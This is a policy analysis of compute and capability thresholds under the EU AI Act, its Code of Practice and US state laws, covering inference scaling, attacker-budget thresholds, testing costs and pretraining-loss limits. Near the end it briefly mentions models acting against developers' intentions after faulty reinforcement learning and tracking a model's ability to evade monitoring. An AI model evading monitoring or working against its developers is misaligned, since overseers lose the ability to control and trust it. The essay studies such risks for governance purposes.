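The European Union also uses an amount of computing to decide which AI companies face extra duties, but it counts only the computing used to make a model. Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about ten months to do that many. A voluntary code of practice describes how to evaluate such models and refers several times to the computing used to run them.

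### Which models the rules cover

The presumption is a shortcut for the underlying legal test, which is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the abilities recorded in the most advanced models. This test is itself a capability threshold. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" but sets no operating conditions. Comparing models on equal tokens could therefore give a different result from comparing them on equal money. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro would look stronger against Claude Opus 4.6 on equal money than on equal tokens, because it is much cheaper to run.

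The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters (weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
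- the types of input and output
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The last two criteria concern how many people use a model, but not how many copies run or how much compute each user gets. A model would meet the presumption about reach if 10,000 firms each asked it a few questions a day, but not if one firm ran 10,000 agents around the clock. User numbers help in judging the risk of rare failures but are a poor guide to what a determined team could achieve. Scalability and tools are closer to operating conditions, and the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation, but the annex doesn't explain how to measure either.

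Under the Act, training compute includes the main training run, fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run and another 3 × 10^24 to have a model write practice problems for the new one, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. If the developer instead uses those 3 × 10^24 operations to answer customers' questions after release, they don't count.

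### Trading inference for training

This rule leaves a gap because extra inference can partly replace training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At that rate, the increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens in AISI's hacking tests would improve performance about as much as 4 to 20 times more pre-training. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25.

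In Ord's own, more extreme example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. By the same estimate, four tenfold increases in inference are worth between 81 (3^4) and 10,000 (10^4) times more pre-training, so the thousandfold gain in his example is a fair middle guess.

Hardly anyone could afford to use 10,000 times more inference on every task, so Ord expects people to use it first on a few important ones. That could suit someone building a weapon, who might need only a few answers and be willing to pay thousands of dollars for each. A company serving millions of customers is more constrained, because if it uses 100 times more inference per task on the same chips, it can run only 1% as many copies of the model.

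Ord doesn't think governments should necessarily abandon training thresholds. Models with more training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the threshold. Regulators could add a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have trained further to make use of long reasoning, but this would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main advantage. They could also rely more on capability tests that assume a large inference budget.

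### Whether the gains level off

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) replies to Ord. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it independently during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, which would achieve much less if developers could get around it with inference.

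The reply groups public benchmark results by training compute and by the number of tokens used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. Extra tokens raised scores by less and less until scores stopped rising. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300.

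Ruiloba Portilla puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fit Ord's estimate. If the exchange rate held for larger shortfalls in training, making up for a thousandfold shortfall would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times more inference, and Ord's example uses 10,000. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord therefore largely agree on the exchange rate but disagree about how far it extends. Ruiloba Portilla thinks each amount of training has a ceiling that no amount of inference can raise.

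The evidence for diminishing returns is better than the evidence for a fixed ceiling. The curves mostly compare different models, so scores may drop at high token counts only because the models using the most tokens were not the best ones. The budgets were also small. Across GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, 1.6 million tokens is about 8,000 per question, while models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. The reply also leaves out repeated attempts, as its author acknowledges, although they are the simplest way for an attacker with a reliable checker to succeed by spending more money.

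The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one half-year to the next, so any limit on useful tokens is not fixed. The value of extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on the tau2-bench benchmark, the smaller one gained more. A regulator could not use a single rate to convert inference compute into training compute for every kind of danger.

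Training compute is still a reasonable way to choose which companies must test their models, but the 10^25 figure may soon select too many. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces their part of the code, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 within a few years. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A token budget fixed in a statute could go out of date in the same way.

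California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher compute threshold of 10^26 training operations, and they reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both require these developers to publish a safety framework but let them define their own capability thresholds. Neither law prescribes a token budget, an elicitation effort or a number of instances for the tests. California counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, but not the compute that customers use to run the model. Developers must generally report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Ord notes that the EU could adopt capability tests with large inference budgets under its existing law, because the AI Act allows designation by capability, but California could not under SB 53.

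### What the Code requires of testers

Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. One of its opening principles is that risk assessment should include "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as developers can reasonably foresee them.

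The Code's main rule on elicitation is in Appendix 3.2. Companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, "such as by adapting test-time compute" (another name for inference compute), scaffolds and tools, and by fine-tuning the model. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, and must also match the way people are expected to use the model. OpenAI's policy contains a similar instruction, which OpenAI can change at any time, unlike the Code's.

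| Condition | What the Code requires | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Inference budget | "Adequate compute budgets", including for long runs and re-runs | None |
| Elicitation effort | State of the art, and at least equal to that of likely misusers | None |
| Testers' time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests | At least 20 business days in most cases |
| Number of instances | Enough compute to run tests in parallel | None |
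| Success rate | No general rule | None |

Running tests in parallel lets testers finish sooner, but it differs from testing a team of agents that work together. The Code lists parallelisation and access to other AI models as possible sources of risk, so a company that tested only single agents would have to explain why teams didn't matter for its model.

When companies decide how to protect their models from theft, the Code requires them to consider outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That sum would pay for more than 50,000 runs like those on OpenBSD. But nothing requires a company to assume the same budget when it tests what someone could do by misusing the model. The drafters were evidently willing to state an attacker's resources, so the lack of figures for misuse tests doesn't show that such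 figures are impossible to write.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight companies with Appendix 3.2. It credits at least one with adapting inference compute, by setting flexible token limits in hacking tests and allowing five attempts per task in some weapons tests. Both practices comply with the rule, but so would allowing 500 attempts, which would be far more likely to reveal a rare success.

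### Risk tiers and safety margins

The Code calls capability thresholds "systemic-risk tiers". Companies write their own tiers and must justify them. For each of the main dangers, such as weapons or hacking, the tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

The word "measurable" could matter a great deal. As the OpenBSD search showed, whether a model "can find serious unknown flaws" has no single answer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reasonably argue that a tier worded like that isn't measurable until the company states the operating conditions. A company could reply that its testing procedure supplies them. The Code's text allows either reading, but its instruction to interpret terms in light of their purpose favours the AI Office.

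Companies must also leave a safety margin that accounts for "under-elicitation" and for improvements after the test. A developer that tested hacking with 1 million tokens should therefore need a wider margin than one that used 50 million. This is a useful incentive to test properly, but the Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, so the incentive works only if the AI Office is willing to challenge a narrow one.

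Two provisions in the Code allow less thorough testing. First, companies run lighter tests between full assessments, and these tests don't have to follow the elicitation rules. Companies may define the trigger points for them by inference compute, among other things. Second, a company can skip independent outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from minor differences that don't matter for the risk. But two models with the same score on a quick benchmark may still differ greatly in capability when given a large token budget. The Code partly guards against this by withdrawing the exemption when a company has other reasonable grounds to think the new model is riskier.

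### Reporting the conditions and keeping them current

Companies must give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. The report describes how they ran the evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities and what resources the testers had, which should include their compute budget. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets at most a summary, without commercially sensitive details. The AI Office can therefore check how many attempts were behind a result of "no successes", but outside readers may not be able to.

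The report must also describe "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the company's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A company might write that the risks are acceptable as long as nobody can spend more than 10 million tokens on a task, which would in effect be an operating condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outside auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions fail.

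The Code lists an "increase in inference compute" as an example of a change that may require an updated report. Suppose a company tested its model with 1 million tokens per task and now wants to sell a version that can use 50 million. If this makes the model materially more capable, the company must complete a full new assessment before it offers that version to customers.

It is less clear what happens when the price of tokens halves, or when someone publishes a script that makes 100 attempts and keeps the best. Neither event is a deliberate change to the model, so the company doesn't have to reassess in advance. It would still have to update its report within a reasonable time if it had grounds to believe its safety case no longer held.

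### The claim that no regime covers inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys threshold regimes and concludes that "none attaches an obligation to inference". It classes the AI Act as silent on the subject. This is right about the Act's numerical trigger, because no amount of inference creates a presumption of systemic risk. But it is wrong about the EU regime as a whole, because the Code requires signatories to consider inference compute when they test, to report the resources they gave their testers, and sometimes to reassess a model when its inference compute increases.

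The Code is voluntary, but the duty to evaluate comes from the Act. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code also informs how the Commission judges companies that comply in some other way, so a company that doesn't sign can still expect questions about its test budgets.

Ansari's criticism is stronger for models that never enter the regime. With a large token budget, the model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations might be as dangerous as one above the threshold. Its developer has to run the Act's evaluations only if someone recognises that it has high-impact capabilities. That would require testing it with a large budget, which the developer isn't yet obliged to do.

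### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Of these powers, the first matters most for operating conditions. If a developer finds no dangerous ability with 1 million tokens and the AI Office finds one with 50 million, the developer will struggle to argue that its budget was adequate.

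According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks aren't enough. The AI Office and companies may therefore work out the meaning of "adequate compute budgets" in private, one company at a time. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets a different part of the Code, on who within a company should manage the risks and with what resources.

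Private talks would do little to make results comparable. GovAI finds that regulators struggle to compare biological evaluations because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) that a decision such as when to stop testing is a judgment about safety, and that companies don't have to disclose it as one. The claim about disclosure is too strong for companies that have signed the Code, which must keep track of their "key decisions" and show them to the AI Office on request, but it is a fair complaint about what the public can see.

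Martino Lena's remedy is a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. If it had entries for token budget, attempts per task and number of agents, the EU could compare companies' tests without first choosing a single budget for all of them.

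## The proposal to define thresholds by an actor's resources

The EU's Code requires testers to match the people who might misuse a model, but it gives no figure for what those people can spend. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI proposed a similar standard. Testers would ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" rather than what a model is capable of.

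The researchers present this as a standard for testing and don't propose new wording for thresholds. But answering the question requires first choosing an actor, a budget and a deadline. A developer that has made those choices for its tests could also write them into the threshold.

### Gains that don't come from the model

Most safety policies assume that training determines what a model can do, and that a developer can therefore measure its abilities once, before release. Goemans and colleagues think this assumption is becoming less true because of "non-model gains", which come from inference, systems and restricted assets.

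Inference gain is the improvement from using more compute to run a model. Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a laptop, but by repeatedly merging its own draft answers, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone can download Qwen and DeepSeek models, so a criminal who can't get past the safeguards on a leading model may be able to run a weaker one for longer instead.

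Systems gain is the added capability that comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a zero-day. Simple tools add less as models improve, but complicated scaffolds can add more. With each generation of models, a developer's tests could therefore fall further behind what the best outside users achieve.

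Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified lists of software flaws or unpublished data on enhanced pathogens. It is hard to estimate because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

To find the most a model could ever do, a tester would have to try every budget, secret dataset and scaffold, including those nobody has built yet. This is why the researchers call the capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". Testing what one actor could do is a finite task, since a tester can spend $10,000 in a month. The researchers concede that even then a developer may not anticipate everything users will get out of the model.

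They also consider the objection that the model still limits what an actor can do. Big Sleep and most other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can cause serious harm as cheap models improve, even if the best models keep their lead. This is a good reason for a threshold to name the actor, because one that describes only the ability doesn't account for more people having it.

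### A vague threshold, rewritten

The Frontier Model Forum gives a typical example of a capability that developers specify in advance, which is helping people "with basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It describes the attackers' skill but gives no budget, deadline or success rate. A threshold for hacking might be vaguer still:

> The model can steal data from a well-defended company network.

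With the operating conditions written in, it might become:

> Three people with ordinary IT training, using the model and publicly available scaffolds, would have at least an even chance of stealing data from a well-defended company network. They may spend up to $10,000 on inference within 30 days and run up to 100 copies of the model at once.

The figures are invented, but they let a tester work out how many attempts the attackers get. If an attempt costs c dollars and takes h hours, then a budget of B dollars, a deadline of T hours and n copies allow

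k = the smaller of B / c and n × T / h

attempts. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so $10,000 would pay for 117 attempts. If each takes 20 hours, 100 copies could make 3,600 attempts in 30 days. The attackers would therefore run out of money long before they ran out of time, and they would need only four copies. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 a run, the money would cover about 8,400 attempts, so the limit of 3,600 would apply instead.

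The more attempts a model gets, the lower the success rate it needs. For an even chance of succeeding at least once, it needs a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt with 117 independent attempts, but only about 0.02% with 3,600. A cheap model can therefore cross this threshold with about one-thirtieth of the success rate that an expensive model needs.

Under the new wording, "well-defended" still needs a definition, perhaps a named test network with people defending it, and testers still have to judge what three IT workers could set up without help. But an auditor could check whether the testers paid for 117 attempts, and the original sentence gives testers no reason to pay for that many.

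McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a curve over inference compute, state the other rules of the test, and compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. A curve works well with a threshold that states a budget, because readers can check the score at $10,000 and see whether it is still rising. If the developer later decides that $10,000 was too low, it can read the $30,000 result from the same curve, provided the original test went that far.

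### Tokens, dollars and other units

The limit doesn't have to be in dollars. Each of the possible units goes out of date in a different way.

| Unit | What can change the verdict on the same weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A scaffold that uses fewer tokens | Ignores price |
| Operations | Software that needs fewer operations | Outsiders usually can't count them |
| Dollars | Cheaper chips, or a new price for the model | The developer may control the price |
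| Share of a company's compute | The company buys chips | Doesn't describe outside attackers |
| Ratio to human cost | Changes in token prices or wages | Sets no limit on total spending |

Tokens are easy to count and cap, but a token isn't a fixed amount of text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit of 10 million tokens therefore gives an Anthropic model less text to work with. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

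A token limit also doesn't account for the price of tokens. Suppose DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 1% chance of completing an attack in a run of 100 million tokens. A limit of 100 million tokens would allow one attempt, while a limit of $85 would allow 71 attempts, with a 51% chance of at least one success. If tokens became even cheaper, more people could afford the attack, but whether the model crossed a token-based threshold would not change.

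A limit stated in operations accounts for the size of the model, because reading or writing a token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. A limit of 10^19 operations therefore allows about 50 million tokens for a model that uses 100 billion weights, and 500 million for one that uses 10 billion. But developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so outsiders couldn't check whether a test had reached the limit.

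Money is closest to what restricts an attacker, but a dollar limit becomes outdated quickly. Irregular estimated that solutions cost a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate assumed the same price per token, so the saving came from using fewer tokens. That kind of progress would show up under either a token limit or a dollar limit. A price cut would show up only under a dollar limit, and it can make an unchanged model cross the threshold, as in the hypothetical break-in.

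That is inconvenient for the developer, but it is the right result, since more people can now afford the attack. It matters most for open weights, which the developer can't recall. If prices halve every year and people use the weights for three years, $10,000 at the end of that period will buy as much as $80,000 does today. A developer about to publish weights should therefore test with the larger sum.

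A share of a company's compute grows with the company. If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, 5% of a company's compute would run 4.6 times as many agents as it did a year earlier. A ratio to human cost, such as Anthropic's factor of five, at least compares the model with something people understand, but it would allow a budget of $50 million for an attack that would cost human attackers $10 million.

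Dollars seem the best unit for misuse thresholds, provided the developer also records the number of tokens, the price and the date so that others can recalculate the figure later. A share of compute or a ratio to human cost makes more sense when a company is deciding whether AI could take over its research.

### False precision and tests that stop at the limit

One objection to the rewritten threshold is that its figures, such as $10,000, are more precise than the evidence supports. Nobody knows what a typical criminal group would spend, and measured success rates are too uncertain to distinguish a 49% chance from a 51% chance.

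Both points are true, but leaving out the number still leaves a guess in place, because a tester has to stop spending at some point and that point becomes the assumed budget. The developer can make clear that the figure is rough by choosing budgets far apart, say $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and giving a verdict for each. Misjudging the attackers' budget by a factor of two would then rarely matter.

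A developer might also exploit the spending limit. It could spend exactly $10,000, find a 45% chance of success and declare the model below the threshold, although spending less than $12,000 would have raised the chance to 50%. A developer that sells access to its model could raise the price so that $10,000 bought fewer attempts.

Requiring tests to continue to several times the limit would expose the near miss. For stolen or published weights, testers could calculate the price from chip rental rates, which the developer doesn't set. Some gaming would remain, but a vague threshold is easier to game because a developer can interpret it generously. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly judge a concrete metric harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. They still think that either the companies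 must act in good faith or competent auditors must check them.

### The cost of showing that a model falls short

McFadyen and colleagues describe testing over a wide range of budgets as costly but necessary. A stated budget shows how costly testing can be, because to rule out an attacker, a tester has to spend more than the attacker would.

Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold, so that the attackers' k attempts give an even chance of at least one success:

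(1 − p)^k = 1/2

A tester who makes n attempts on this model will see nothing but failures with probability (1/2)^(n/k). For a run of failures to rule out such a model with 95% confidence, that probability can be no more than 5%, which requires

n ≥ k × log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3k

To rule out an even chance of success for the three IT workers with $10,000, a tester would therefore have to spend about $43,000 on inference for a single task, even if every attempt failed. For a team with $1 million, the tester would have to spend $4.3 million. A more cautious threshold, such as a 10% chance of success, would require 28 times the attackers' budget, which a developer should know before it picks the success rate.

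Testing is expensive, but testers rarely have to pay the full cost. Showing that a model crosses the threshold costs much less if the model is well above it, because successes accumulate quickly. Testers can start with small budgets and continue only if the result is unclear. Partial credit also helps, since testers learn more from a run scored as 20 of 32 steps completed than from one scored only as a failure.

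If the full test is too expensive, the developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold or extrapolate. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for inference gain, because researchers are beginning to find scaling laws for it. They think gains from scaffolds are harder to predict. Extending a smooth curve from $10,000 to $50,000 seems reasonable, but extending it to $5 million would be little better than a guess.

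### Attackers with more money or skill

A threshold about three IT workers with $10,000 doesn't cover an intelligence agency, which has far more money. The developer could write separate thresholds for different attackers, each with its own safeguards. Filters on a public chatbot do most to stop novices, while strong protection of the weights is the main defence against a government.

Skill can also replace money, because an expert who knows where to look needs fewer runs. Testers can account for this by letting an expert guide some of the runs or, more crudely, by raising the budget. This is one reason the threshold should describe the attackers as well as state a dollar figure.

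Neither method works for restricted assets, because a company can't test a model with classified data it isn't allowed to see. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities, but warn that results from one set of secret assets may not apply to another.

They also discuss whether cloud companies could detect misuse by looking for unusual spikes in inference compute, but doubt that the amounts involved would stand out. The rewritten threshold supports that doubt, because its budget of $10,000 over 30 days is about $330 a day, which many small software companies could easily spend.

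### Keeping the numbers current

Prices and scaffolds change much faster than boards and parliaments amend their rules, so a threshold that specifies many figures might need constant revision. The simplest remedy is to describe the attackers and the harm in the main text and put the figures in an annex with a fixed review date. A limit of "$10,000 at prices on the day of the test" also needs less revision than a limit in tokens, because the same money buys more tokens as inference gets cheaper.

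The developer can also calculate when to test again. Suppose an even chance of success costs $80,000 today and the limit is $10,000. If prices halve each year, the unchanged model will cross the threshold in three years. If they fall by three-quarters each year, it will take 18 months. A new scaffold could bring the date forward without warning, so Goemans and colleagues recommend monitoring public leaderboards and code-sharing sites after release.

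### Testing until the curve flattens

A tester could avoid choosing a budget by raising it until the score stops improving. This would work for HealthBench, where scores levelled off early, but not for AISI's shorter hacking tasks, where every model's score was still rising at the cap.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that even a curve that looks flat may reflect a turn limit or a timeout, and that a different scaffold might have raised the score further. With repeated independent attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of success keeps rising toward 100% unless the model has no chance at all. A strict version of the rule would therefore measure what someone with unlimited money could do, which is of little use to a company deciding how to protect a chatbot.

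The rule is more useful for saving money under a stated budget. If the curve has been flat for some time with several scaffolds and the score is far below the threshold, the tester has little reason to spend the rest of the $10,000.

### Disclosure as an alternative

A developer could instead keep its threshold general and publish the conditions of its tests. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, already covers much of this information, including results under alternative test conditions and the findings that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

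Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining 7, which included full details of elicitation and specific conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the comparison doesn't show whether developers would follow it.

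One of their examples shows how an unexplained test condition can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. When the test's makers required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

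Official guidance is moving in the same direction. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, lists elicitation experiments as a step in test design.

Disclosure is easier than agreeing on numbers, and a developer could start with its next model. It would also provide evidence for choosing the numbers later, since few people know what budgets companies use. But the developer would still decide what its results mean, and no rule would require it to use a larger budget.

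### Pretraining loss as an alternative

A measure that doesn't depend on inference at all would avoid the whole problem. The leading candidate is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions. For a text of N tokens, it is

loss = −(1/N) × (the sum of log p over all N tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50%. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. The tester doesn't have to choose a token budget, a scaffold or a number of attempts, because the model only reads a fixed text.

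In November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using this measure to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. He also proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

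Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The figures are in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score in the table is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

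| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A developer needs an upper bound to declare a model below a capability threshold.

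The other drawbacks Kaplan raises concern incentives. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gave every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite loss, but could still be very capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

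He also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions a related problem, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues expect such unused progress to build up, so a company that dropped the limit could catch up very quickly. They would still welcome the limit as part of a wider set of rules.

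Loss also depends on the choice of unit. It is an average per token, so a company that divides text into more tokens gets a lower figure for the same skill. A model with a loss of 0.9 per token at 1.5 tokens per word and a model with a loss of 0.675 per token at 2 tokens per word both have a loss of 1.35 per word. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in training methods and data also make model families hard to compare.

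A loss limit can go out of date as quickly as a dollar limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss on OpenAI's test text fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.02 below the best current model would last about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. The exact rates are uncertain because the test text is small and comes from OpenAI's own code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

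Pretraining loss does not reflect any of the gains that Goemans and colleagues describe, because adding a better scaffold or using a hundred times more inference compute leaves it unchanged. It is therefore more useful for deciding how fast companies should build stronger models than for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

Kaplan also wants developers to track a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score could be the Epoch Capabilities Index. But benchmark scores can depend on the token budget, so anyone who set a limit on the index would again have to state how much inference compute each model may use.
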